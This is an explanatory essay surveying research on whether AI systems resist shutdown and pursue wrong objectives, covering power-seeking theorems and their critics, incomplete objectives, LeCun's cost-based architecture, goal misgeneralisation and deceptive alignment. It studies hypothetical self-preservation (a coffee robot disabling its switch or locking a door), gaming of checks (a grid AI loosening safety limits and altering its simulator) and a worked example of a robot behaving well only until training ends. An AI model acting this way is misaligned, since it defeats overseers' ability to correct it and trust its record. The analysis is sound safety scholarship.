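LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which was a reasonable point in 2019. Developers trained each system in advance, he said, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he thought the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. Companies have since built AI agents that work through long tasks on their own, including the ones that broke into Hugging Face. These agents are still trained in advance, so researchers can't use the coffee calculation to predict what they will do and have had to run shutdown experiments to find out.

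Bengio suspected that the two sides also applied different standards. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not take that risk with humanity's existence. If so, they could agree on every number in the coffee example and still disagree about what to build.

### From one robot to most goals

The coffee robot has only one goal, and shutdown resistance is a general tendency only if many different goals lead to it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) offer what they call the first formal theory of such tendencies. They cite the Scientific American article and the Facebook debate for the view that fears about power-seeking AI come from treating machines like people.

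The method keeps the environment the same and varies the rewards. In a simple example, a robot must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the hall. A reward function gives these states 3, 2 and 1 points in one of six possible orders. Being off gets the 3 points in two of them, and in the other four the robot does better by staying on. If there were 99 places to stay instead of two, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of the orders, because there are more ways to be on than off.

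The theorems use the phrase "most reward functions" in a similar sense. Any reward function can be turned into others by shuffling its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, whichever function you start with, at least as many of all its possible shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

They define the power of a state as the best score that the machine could achieve from there on, averaged over possible reward functions:

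POWER(s, g) = [(1 − g)/g] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the optimal policy starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the machine cannot control it, and the factor at the front keeps the result finite as g approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. A robot that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

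One of the paper's two main results is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Roughly, if the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures after another, most reward functions favour the first action. This holds for any discount rate, but real environments are rarely symmetrical enough for the result to apply.

The other result applies to many more environments and, unlike the first, covers shutdown. It assumes that the machine maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Such a machine tends not to stay in any particular state forever, so it tends to avoid being switched off if off is a state it can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most don't resemble the game's usual score. The assumption about an unlimited future matters because a short delay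 then doesn't lower the machine's average reward. The argument that the coffee robot will disable its switch, however unlikely anyone is to use it, needs a similar assumption.

The theorems also assume a finite number of states, an environment that the machine can fully observe, and a machine that acts optimally. Real AI systems rarely meet these conditions, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture that machines that act optimally would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

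It is also not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In an example from the paper's appendix, one route has a power of 3/4 and the other has a power of 2/3, but when the rewards are random, the less powerful route is optimal with probability 2/3. The route with more power is therefore not the best one for most goals. Similarly, the coffee robot left its switch alone when the penalty for delay was large enough.

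### Does the count predict what an AI will do?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random, but they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the gap between counting the reward functions that favour power-seeking and predicting what an AI will do is much more serious than this suggests.

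Thorstad imagines a machine that values being switched off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It would shut itself down. Most ways of rearranging these values among the states would make it avoid shutdown, but the machine acts on the values it has. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the machine could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. The fact that the two numbers can be swapped on paper doesn't show that he could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

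He also proposes reversing the theorem's effect by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the machine can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. In the earlier example, the robot might choose between the kitchen, the hall and 98 states in Dreamland. A Dreamland state then gets the highest reward in 98 per cent of the orders, so most reward functions favour going there for good.

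Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad options. If they accept that most machines would choose Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make machines harmless. If they say that a sophisticated machine would treat all of Dreamland much like being switched off, they have given up predicting what it will do by counting states.

This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast. The number of states depends partly on how somebody chose to describe the environment, and a real machine's behaviour shouldn't depend on that. But the coffee robot example doesn't rely on the theorem. The robot avoids being switched off because of its actual reward function, and it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason, since there is no coffee there. Russell's argument gives engineers a reason to examine the incentives a particular objective creates, whereas the theorem was supposed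 to predict behaviour before anyone knows the objective.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) objects to Bostrom's inference that many agents are likely to pursue whatever would help with many goals. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on what the pursuit would require, how risky it is, and what else the agent could do instead.

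His example is a superintelligence called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no need to improve her own mind or hoard resources, and doing so would only delay the milk. This agrees with Russell's coffee robot example if nobody is likely to interfere with the delivery. When p is 0, the condition for disabling the switch becomes g > 1, which is impossible because g is a discount. If there is a real chance that someone will stop Sia on the way to the shop, she faces the same calculation as the coffee robot.

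Gallow then asks what Sia would do if we knew nothing about her goals. He gives each way the world could turn out a random score, independent of the others. In any single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, she is then equally likely to prefer either one. She would therefore be as likely to prefer disabling an off switch as leaving it alone.

But he does find three tendencies. When there are more than two actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. She is also more likely to choose actions that give her more choices later, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.

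The last two come from the same kind of counting as the theorem. Suppose that on each of five days Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If the prizes' scores come from the same random distribution, the first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so she waits on the first day four times in five. Now suppose she can either keep her desires and choose between two prizes, or change her desires so that she will take the first prize. She might also care whether her desires changed, so taking the first prize with changed desires counts as a third outcome. Two of the three outcomes involve keeping her desires, so with the same kind of random scores she keeps them two times in three.

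But a tendency to seek more choices can work against survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. The tendency makes her much more likely to play, despite a one in six chance of dying. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some grains of truth but is "mostly false", and that it doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

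Gallow's argument is strong against anyone who tries to predict an AI's behaviour while knowing nothing about its goals. It is weaker against Russell, because an objective that engineers write for a robot isn't random in Gallow's sense. Sia's random desires cover every detail of how events unfold, so she might dislike locking doors as much as she likes delivering milk. The coffee robot's objective gives the same score to a prompt delivery whether the kitchen door is locked or open. Unless somebody adds a penalty for locking people out, nothing in the objective offsets the advantage of doing so. A system trained on a great deal of human writing might have preferences about many more details, and it would be harder to predict which strategies they favour.

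Keeping the same desires is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, and it is also the one that threatens LeCun's plan to correct objectives later. Gallow notes that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a later philosophical paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes even this item, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it still has. That may be right about rationality, but a planner like LeCun's scores possible futures using its current cost function. If it predicts that someone's change to that function will lead to worse results by its current standard, it will prefer a plan that prevents the change.

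### How much resistance?

A machine with some reason to seek power may have stronger reasons not to. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people in other states. The penalty on the coffee robot's button likewise gives the machine something else to care about. These philosophers explain why LeCun's remedy could work, but they don't show whether engineers can build the right concerns into a machine.

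Thorstad distinguishes the claim that an AI would pursue power from the claim that it would pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. He thinks that arguments for existential risk need the second claim, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorem by Turner and colleagues establishes it. The coffee robot example doesn't establish it either, because the robot only needs to disable one switch and then has no use for more power unless something else threatens the delivery. But a robot that locks a door to protect a coffee delivery has still defeated a safeguard that engineering control relies on, even if it never pursues anything else.

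*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a conclusion between those of Bostrom and his critics. Using an abstract model of decisions, it finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its final goals. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of attaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This fits a concern Bengio raised near the end of the 2019 debate, that more powerful agents would exploit a badly chosen objective more easily and do more damage, leaving people less time to correct it.

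## Why not simply add safeguards to the cost?

The penalty on the coffee robot's button failed because the robot could lock a door instead, and the natural response is to penalise locked doors too. Whether repeating this makes the robot safe depends on what happens to the things the objective still leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than before it started, however carefully the designers choose the terms they include.

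### What happens to the thing left out

Suppose a pavement is 10 metres wide. Delivery robots have a lane of x = 2 metres, pedestrians have a footpath of y = 2 metres, and nobody uses the other 6 metres. People value both the lane and the footpath, but each extra metre matters less than the one before, so the true value of a layout is:

ln x + ln y

where ln is the natural logarithm. A planning system sets the widths, and its designers have told it only to widen the robots' lane.

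| Layout | Robot lane (x) | Footpath (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Spare space used up | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Footpath nearly gone | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the system takes over the unused space, and the true value doubles even though the objective doesn't include pedestrians. Engineers who test the system at 3, 5 and 7 metres see the objective and the true value rise together. Once the unused space runs out, every gain for the robots narrows the footpath. The objective keeps rising, but the true value begins to fall and drops below its starting level when the footpath is about 42 centimetres wide.

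In the general model, people care about various attributes of the world, and the objective mentions only some of them. The world can hold only so much of everything, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. If the system settles on a best state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the room to raise its score, so it wouldn't yet have reached the best state.

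That alone needn't be a disaster. If a law guaranteed pedestrians 1 metre, the system would stop at 9 metres for the robots and 1 for the footpath, with a true value of 2.20, still better than at the start. To get unlimited losses, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell must also assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall low enough. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can include only two in the objective. Whichever two they pick, overall value in the simulation rises, levels off and then falls below where it began.

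The assumption that everything competes for the same resources is a strong one. A wider robot lane takes space from the footpath, but it doesn't affect the quality of the pedestrians' coffee. The result also describes a system that never stops optimising, whereas one that stopped at 8 metres would have done only good. The theorem therefore shows why good results from early tests are weak evidence about what a stronger optimiser will do with the same objective, but not that every omission is dangerous.

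### Adding the missing term

The obvious repair is to add the footpath to the objective. The system then gives the lane and the footpath 5 metres each, for a true value of 3.22, the best possible. But suppose people also care about a strip of trees, z metres wide, which the designers have again forgotten. If all three start at 2 metres, the true value is ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 2 = 2.08. The system first divides the spare 4 metres between the lane and the footpath, which raises the value to 3.47. The new term protects the footpath but not the trees, so the system then narrows the trees to 10 centimetres to widen the other two, and the value falls to 0.90, well below the initial 2.08.

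Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other repairs can work. One is to make the system leave everything outside its objective as it found it. In the original example, it would then stop at 8 metres for robots and 2 for pedestrians, which is clearly better than where it started. But it is hard to get a machine to leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. Researchers working on *impact minimisation* try to do this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

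The other repair is much closer to LeCun's view, because people revise the objective at regular intervals. With 8 metres of lane and 2 metres of footpath, an extra metre of footpath is worth more than an extra metre of lane, so the designers tell the system to widen the footpath. If it moves the boundary by 1 metre between reviews, the true value rises from 2.77 to 3.04, then 3.18, then 3.22, where the designers stop. They never need a complete objective, because they only have to notice what matters most at the moment. This counts in favour of fixing problems as they appear.

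However, the proof requires the machine to change the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. If it could move the boundary 7.9 metres between reviews, one revision would leave the robots with 10 centimetres and the true value would fall to −0.01. The machine must also be *efficient*, meaning it doesn't destroy things for no gain. Without that assumption, the only plan guaranteed not to lose value is to switch the machine off immediately. Finally, the machine must not hinder people from changing its objective, but the coffee robot had a reason to hinder them.

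### How much would designers have to say?

If people can't keep revising the objective, they have to get it right beforehand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to calculate how much information that would take. It studies what it calls consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes. Other objectives score the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's.

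Their definition of catastrophe relies on a comparison. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective rearranges the world into something nobody would want. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. To stay above it, the designers have to supply at least this much information about what they want:

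bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

D is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, so it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. But that outcome may turn out to be impossible to reach, so the designers need alternatives. They need roughly 1/p of them, where p is the chance that a capable system could achieve the most achievable outcome if it aimed for it.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an AI that maintains the software of a power grid, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the plan might need millions or billions of alternatives. They conclude that this is out of reach. But the bound depends heavily on the inputs. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designers want safety 99 per cent of the time, and p is one in a million, then D is about 9.8 bits and the bound is about 9.8 million bits, or 1.2 megabytes,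 which isn't prohibitive. The terabytes come from describing a whole outcome in detail, whereas D measures only the information needed to find a safe one. With p at one in a million, the bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, though a far smaller p would make it prohibitive even if they were fairly common.

A more basic weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is its assumption that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of another. A guardrail term for collisions is useful because knowing that one collision is bad lets us infer that the next one is too. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a version in which the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the requirement would still be very large. LeCun's reply that engineers need to describe harmful outcomes, not every route to them,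 amounts to saying that there are few groups and that engineers know most of them.

Suppose the designers of the power grid AI reward it for having few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator, which both sound like sensible safeguards. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI therefore loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its software still passes. Engineers can add a term to the cost against either trick once they know about it. Marklund and colleagues agree that no single failure is inevitable, but they worry about the number of possible failures.

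They also prove, in the engineers' favour, that even when designers can supply very little information, some objective will improve on the harmless baseline if the system pursues it weakly enough. Developers already do something similar when they keep a model close to its original behaviour during later training, or stop training early. This fits LeCun's confidence in patches for weak systems. But pursuing an objective weakly limits what the system can achieve, and companies want more capable AI because it can do things they don't know how to do themselves.

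### What would LeCun's cost contain?

LeCun's paper names some terms for the intrinsic cost, and Byrnes goes through them in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, and thinks LeCun is better qualified than most to find out how. But he objects that nobody knows what code to write in the intrinsic cost to get that result.

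He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity. A low-battery term gives a delivery robot a reason to recharge. If the robot predicts that its owner may not recharge it, it also has a reason to flatter the owner or find a way to recharge without asking. A pain term gives it a reason to control people who might damage it or fail to protect it. A curiosity term gives it a reason to avoid depending on people who might keep it on the same dull route. Because a battery always runs down again, LeCun's observation that the coffee robot has nothing left to protect after its delivery doesn't solve the problem here.

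The strength of these incentives depends on the size of the gains and penalties. If its owner always recharges it, the robot has little to gain from controlling the charger, and a small penalty might be enough to stop it from trying. Engineers could also delete the three terms. Byrnes replies that the machine may be unable to learn without curiosity, and that the useful goals would remain. An AI with the goal of designing a better solar cell also benefits from staying in operation and controlling resources.

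Byrnes thinks treating the AI well doesn't solve the problem either. A person with no concern for others may cooperate with people who are kind to him only as long as it benefits him. Designers would therefore have to make kindness one of the AI's own goals, Byrnes thinks. LeCun proposes cost terms for this, such as discomfort at people's pain and pleasure at their joy or praise, but his paper describes them in only a few phrases.

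Byrnes therefore had to guess how engineers might build them. They could collect video from the robot's cameras and ask people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether the people nearby are joyful, whether it is in their company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Each frame's score would be a weighted average of these ratings, with pain lowering the score. The engineers would then train a neural network to predict the score for new frames, freeze the network, and put it in the intrinsic cost.

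Suppose the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, and in their delirium they keep thanking it. The frame could get top marks for interaction, joy, company and praise, with no pain. With equal weights, that is 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40. A visit to a contented customer might get 6, 7, 8 and 2, with 1 for pain, for a total of 22. Byrnes thinks that some failure of this general kind, though not necessarily this one, is fairly likely, and that nothing in the proposal gives a strong reason to rule it out.

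A designer who read this example could add a term for restraint and another for drugs, but the score would still come from a network trained on a limited set of frames, and it might be wrong about scenes unlike any of them. Suppose the AI watches films of happy people because the network scores them almost as highly as real people. It starts editing its own films and finds that a strange texture raises the score far above anything in the training data. Because the network is frozen, this error is never corrected, and the AI now prefers the texture to being with real people. If it also predicts that people will turn the film off, it has a reason to stop them.

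The critic can make similar mistakes. It has learned only from situations the machine has already met, but a planner that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything the critic has learned from. If the critic wrongly gives a bizarre plan a very low cost, the planner will rank that plan near the top. Byrnes calls both problems adversarial, because the machine's own search finds the inputs on which its learned parts are wrong. Computer scientists don't yet know how to make neural networks reliable on such inputs, so he doubts that engineers could patch the problem even if they could reproduce it.

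A reader objected in the comments that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the world model's representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network that scores human happiness more reliable, but said it could make labelling much harder. If a person feels physically good but is distressed, the right label depends on which of these the representation captures, and labellers would have to work that out from a long list of numbers.

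### What have real planners done?

These examples are imaginary, but people who build planners know the underlying problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, distinguishes failures that can all end in the same collision. In one, the designers never put the hazard into the cost, so even a perfect world model wouldn't help. In another, the cost includes the hazard but the world model underestimates it. A planner may also treat a prediction as certain when the world model has flagged it as unreliable. More accurate prediction would help only where the world model is at fault.

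Searching for the best plan makes the errors worse, because the plans that look best are often those with over-optimistic predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a world model whose confidence is right on average may still be overconfident about the plans a planner picks. They cite several studies of planning beyond a model's training data, where this is a known problem. Most of the evidence comes from tests in limited environments that measure scores or violations of costs specified by researchers, so it doesn't show how often a deployed robot would hurt someone.

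In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a faulty cost. He studied a small world model of the JEPA type that LeCun favours, in a toy environment of two rooms joined by a door. The planner had to reach a goal shown in an image. Its cost was the squared distance between the model's representations of the imagined final state and the goal. The planner reached 94 per cent of goals 25 steps away, but only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away.

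The cost caused the failures. The world model's predictions were still good at 75 steps, three times the planner's longest horizon. But the cost rose with the true distance to the goal only up to about 80 units, then flattened out, and beyond about 120 units it began to fall. A planner far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures, it finished further from the goal than it had started.

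Singh replaced the cost and left the rest of the system alone. One replacement worked out the position from the representation with a simple linear formula and measured the distance to the goal. The other was a small neural network that had learned to estimate how many steps apart two states were. He tested both on this model and on the one released by the original developers. With goals 100 steps away, the planner reached these shares of them:

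| Planning cost | Reproduced model | Original developers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Original squared distance | 26.0% | 14.0% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88.0% | 70.0% |
| Learned number of steps | 98.0% | 34.0% |

On the reproduced model, the learned cost did best because it captured more than distance, assigning a cost about 24 per cent higher to a goal on the other side of the wall than to one equally far away in the same room. On the original developers' model, the simpler cost did much better. Singh traced this to the network having learned from real frames, while the planner used it to score imagined ones. This raised its error by 74 per cent on the developers' model, compared with 3 per cent on the reproduced one. Training it on imagined states as well reduced the increase to 11 per cent, but the planner still reached only 34 per cent of the goals.

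This is evidence about competence, since nothing in the two rooms can be harmed and a planner that wanders away from its goal isn't resisting anyone. The study is small, with 50 attempts per result and one training run per model, but it shows that a cost can guide a planner well toward near goals and steer it away from distant ones. It also shows that a learned cost can fail when a planner applies it to states unlike its training examples. Engineers can take some comfort that Singh found the fault and fixed most of it on a four-core laptop, without retraining the world model. He could do so because the planner visibly missed its goal. If it had reached the goal but trampled a flower bed that the cost didn't cover, its perfect score would have hidden the damage.

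### Can a cost be both immutable and editable?

LeCun wants people to correct objectives when problems appear, but he also wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable. Changing the cost's formula only between versions would allow both. Even then, a term such as discomfort at people's pain would also depend on learned representations, which keep changing while the machine is in use.

Suppose the world model describes each nearby person with 100 numbers, and the fourth number is high when the person is in pain. The engineers write a term that penalises a high fourth number, then freeze the term. The robot keeps learning from what it sees, and a month later the fourth number mostly reflects how loudly somebody is talking. The unchanged term now makes the robot avoid noisy people and ignore quiet people who are in pain. Byrnes raised this problem in reply to the reader's comment and said he was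 confused about how the design was supposed to work.

The engineers could freeze the representations too, but then the robot would struggle to learn about anything new. They could instead keep adjusting the term to match the representations, but then the cost would no longer be immutable and someone would have to check every adjustment. Another commenter suggested treating immutability as a matter of degree. An "immutable" part would learn very slowly, only as fast as engineers release new versions, and the upper levels of the world model would also have to change slowly so that people could keep track of them. The commenter thought the upper levels might need to stay nearly the same over any five-year period. This restriction resembles the speed limit in the pavement example. A company would probably find it hard to accept while its competitors updated their models every few months.

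An immutable formula also doesn't protect its inputs. If the pain term depends on what the robot perceives, the robot can lower its cost by turning its camera away from an injured pedestrian. A term that uses the world model's best estimates about unseen people would be harder to cheat this way, as long as something kept those estimates accurate for people the robot never looks at.

### Hard constraints and cautious planning

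Perhaps safety shouldn't depend on a sum of costs. Hard constraints would avoid that, but engineers can only write constraints against hazards they have thought of, and they also have to choose what kind of constraint to write. Wang and colleagues point out that a limit on average cost, a limit on the probability of an event and a rule that applies to every trip guarantee different things.

Suppose one route has a 1 per cent chance of brushing someone's sleeve, which is assigned a cost of 1, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crushing someone's foot, which is assigned a cost of 100. Both routes have an average cost of 0.01, so a limit on average cost cannot distinguish them. A rule that allows contact on no more than 1 trip in 1,000 rejects the first route and permits the second. Both safeguards work as specified, but neither would satisfy a designer who wanted to prevent serious injuries.

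Engineers can also put a separate monitor between the planner and the motors. This safeguard is useful because it doesn't depend on the planner choosing safe actions. But suppose the planner chooses to drive into a crowd, and the monitor brakes before anyone is hurt. If the robot's log pairs the planner's decision with the harmless result, the world model may learn that driving into crowds is safe, so the log has to record the action the robot actually carried out. Wang and colleagues cite simulation experiments in which the handling of such records affected what a system learned, though the experiments didn't test whether a retrained world model became dangerous.

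Planning can also take uncertainty into account, for example by accepting a plan only if a second world model also predicts no harm. In the earlier example, the world model missed the harm in one plan in 1,000, so about 100 of the 100,000 harmful plans looked harmless. If the second model has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will miss the harm in only one plan in a million, and the expected number of harmful plans accepted falls from 100 to 0.1. But two models trained on the same videos will probably make some of the same errors. If the second model misses half of the harmful plans that the first one misses, about 50 still get through.

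Caution about predictions helps only with prediction errors, and the planner that drove over the flower bed correctly predicted what would happen to the flowers. Engineers could also penalise plans that differ too much from familiar situations. Byrnes thinks this could be the start of a promising approach, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple the machine's ability to learn, make new connections and do research. A delivery robot can still do its job if it avoids unfamiliar situations, but an AI meant to discover new medicines can't.

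### Do humans show that it can be done?

Humans have selfish drives and are often kind anyway, so some mechanism in the brain must be able to produce concern for others. Byrnes often makes this argument himself. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks LeCun's goal is impossible in principle. It also applies more directly to LeCun's architecture than to most, because he took inspiration from the brain.

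Engineers can't yet write the brain's social drives into the cost, because nobody has worked out how they operate in enough detail to copy them. The drives may also depend on growing up with a human body, among other people and at human speed, which would be impractical for an AI. And people who have these drives still sometimes advance their own interests at the expense of others, which is tolerable partly because nobody is much more powerful than everyone else.

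Other readers of Byrnes's post were more hopeful about changing the design. One suggested adding separate networks that translate the world model's states into readable text, along with a module to control how altruistic the AI is. LeCun's architecture helps because it separates the world model, the critic and the cost, so engineers know where to look. Byrnes agrees that this separation matters, and adds that if people could read the trained critic well enough to check whether it favours the plans they want, they might not need a perfect intrinsic cost. Nobody has yet shown that people can read a large critic that well. The commenter who proposed the translating networks also didn't know how to train them alongside the critic, though the problem didn't seem insurmountable.

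LeCun could fairly say that his paper was a sketch in which every part was unfinished. Byrnes anticipated this reply and compared the project to bioengineering a new intelligent species. If the plan for making that species care about people was only a few vague sentences, he would want the other work to stop until somebody had a better plan. He argues that if researchers finish the world model and the planner first, and perhaps publish them as open source, anyone will be able to build a capable machine with a badly chosen cost before anyone knows how to write a good one.

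## Will a trained AI pursue the objective it was given?

Most of today's AI systems are trained. Even if engineers gave such a system an objective that left nothing out, it could score perfectly on that objective while pursuing something else, as the yellow-door robot did in its first town.

### What training changes

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score, and changes its parameters by this rule:

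change in parameters = learning rate × score × direction that makes the chosen actions more likely

The rule that updates the system during training does not include the formula used to calculate the score. The system receives only the resulting number, and a high number strengthens whatever process led to the actions.

Suppose a robot earns 20 points for delivering to the right house and loses one point per minute, and every delivery takes 12 minutes. The right house then earns 20 − 12 = 8 points and the wrong one earns −12. If every customer has a yellow door, a robot that reads addresses and a robot that looks for yellow doors both average 8, and training on more such trips would not favour either. If 2 per cent of customers have blue doors, the yellow-door robot averages 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 12 = 7.6, and training can begin to favour the address reader.

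*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known analysis of this problem. It distinguishes the purpose for which people select a system from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A planning algorithm does search, and a neural network might learn to do the same if planning helps it score well. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, because it is an optimiser produced by another optimiser, the training process.

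Besides the specification gap, another can open between the training formula and the goal the network learns. Researchers call the task of closing it *inner alignment*. Hubinger and colleagues compare this gap to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy, and say the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimiser are very poorly understood.

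### The coin at the end of the level

A trained system can learn the wrong goal whether or not it contains a planner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave what they call the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else scored. During training, it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Everything else varied from level to level, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

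The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It was using its skills to "go right" instead of "get the coin". The two goals had earned identical scores throughout training.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a test score can easily hide this. An agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the trained agent's score would look like partial success, but the small difference may only reflect that agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

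In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to pursue an instrumental subgoal for its own sake. This matters for the debate about instrumental convergence because a trained system might keep gathering a resource even where a perfect planner would see no further use for it.

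Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They calculate how probable the system's path would be if it were heading for some goal, and compare this with the path's probability under a policy that has no goal. In a small grid world where they had moved the goal, the method gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. It gave 0.07 to a path that got stuck because the starting point had moved. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so engineers can't simply run it on a chatbot.

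The experiments also showed that more varied training can help. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the goal appeared across quite a large region.

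This remedy requires engineers to know what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew because they had deliberately fixed the coin's position. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if simpler goals are easier to learn, the task gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complicated. If describing the intended goal takes 20 bits, there are about a million shorter descriptions, and if it takes 40 bits, there are about a trillion. Training would have to include a situation that counts against each of these simpler goals. The task is easier than this count suggests, because one well-chosen situation can rule out many wrong goals. For example, a coin in the middle of the level counts against "go right", "go to the wall" and "go as far as possible".

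### When good behaviour pays

The CoinRun agent did not hide its wrong goal, and anyone who moved the coin could see it. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about a system that has the wrong goal but scores well because it understands that training will change it if it scores badly. They call this *deceptive alignment*.

They illustrate it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips. The designers can modify it during the first two, which are training, but will leave it alone during the last three. The robot knows all this.

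1. If it goes to B on the first trip, the designers change its goal to A. It reaches B once in total.
2. If it goes to A on the first two trips, the designers see nothing to correct.
3. It then goes to B on the remaining three trips, so it reaches B three times.

Three is more than one, so the robot behaves perfectly until training ends. Until then, its records are identical to those of a robot whose objective really is to reach A.

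Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen. First, the system's goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. Suppose each trip's delay multiplies the value of reaching B by 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 2.20, still more than the 1 point for going to B immediately. If the factor is 0.6, waiting is worth only about 0.71, so the robot goes to B on the first trip and reveals its goal. Second, the system must have some model of the objective that training selects for. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

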